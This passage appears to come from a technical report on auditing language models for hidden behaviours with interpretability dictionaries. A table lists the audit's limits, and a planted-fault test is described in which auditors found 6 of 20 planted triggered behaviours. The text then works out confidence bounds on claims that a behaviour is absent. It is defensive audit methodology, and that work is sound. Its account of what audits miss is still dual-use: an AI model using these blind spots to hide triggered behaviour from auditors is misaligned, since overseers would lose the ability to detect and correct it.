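| Frequency floor | no tested descriptions for latents that fire less than once in 71,000 tokens | which contexts the descriptions probably miss |
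| Latents excluded | 30% had too few examples | how much of the dictionary the average score leaves out |
| Share unexplained | described latents cover 45% of the variance, the whole dictionary 80% | how much is undescribed, and how much the dictionary itself fails to rebuild |
| Planted tests | auditors found 6 of 20 behaviours whose triggers appeared in the sample | a rough value for the last three steps of the chain |

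Tests with planted faults would replace the guesses in the worked example with a measurement, although natural faults may be harder or easier to find than planted ones. Twenty tests would also leave a lot of uncertainty. If the auditor found 6 of 20 planted faults, the estimated success rate would be 30%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 12% to 54%.

With these entries, the auditors could write that they did not see the behaviour in 100,000 prompts, and that in similar use it probably occurs on fewer than 3 prompts in 100,000, provided they would have recognised it. They would need a new sample to support the claim whenever the developer retrained the model or people began using it for something else.
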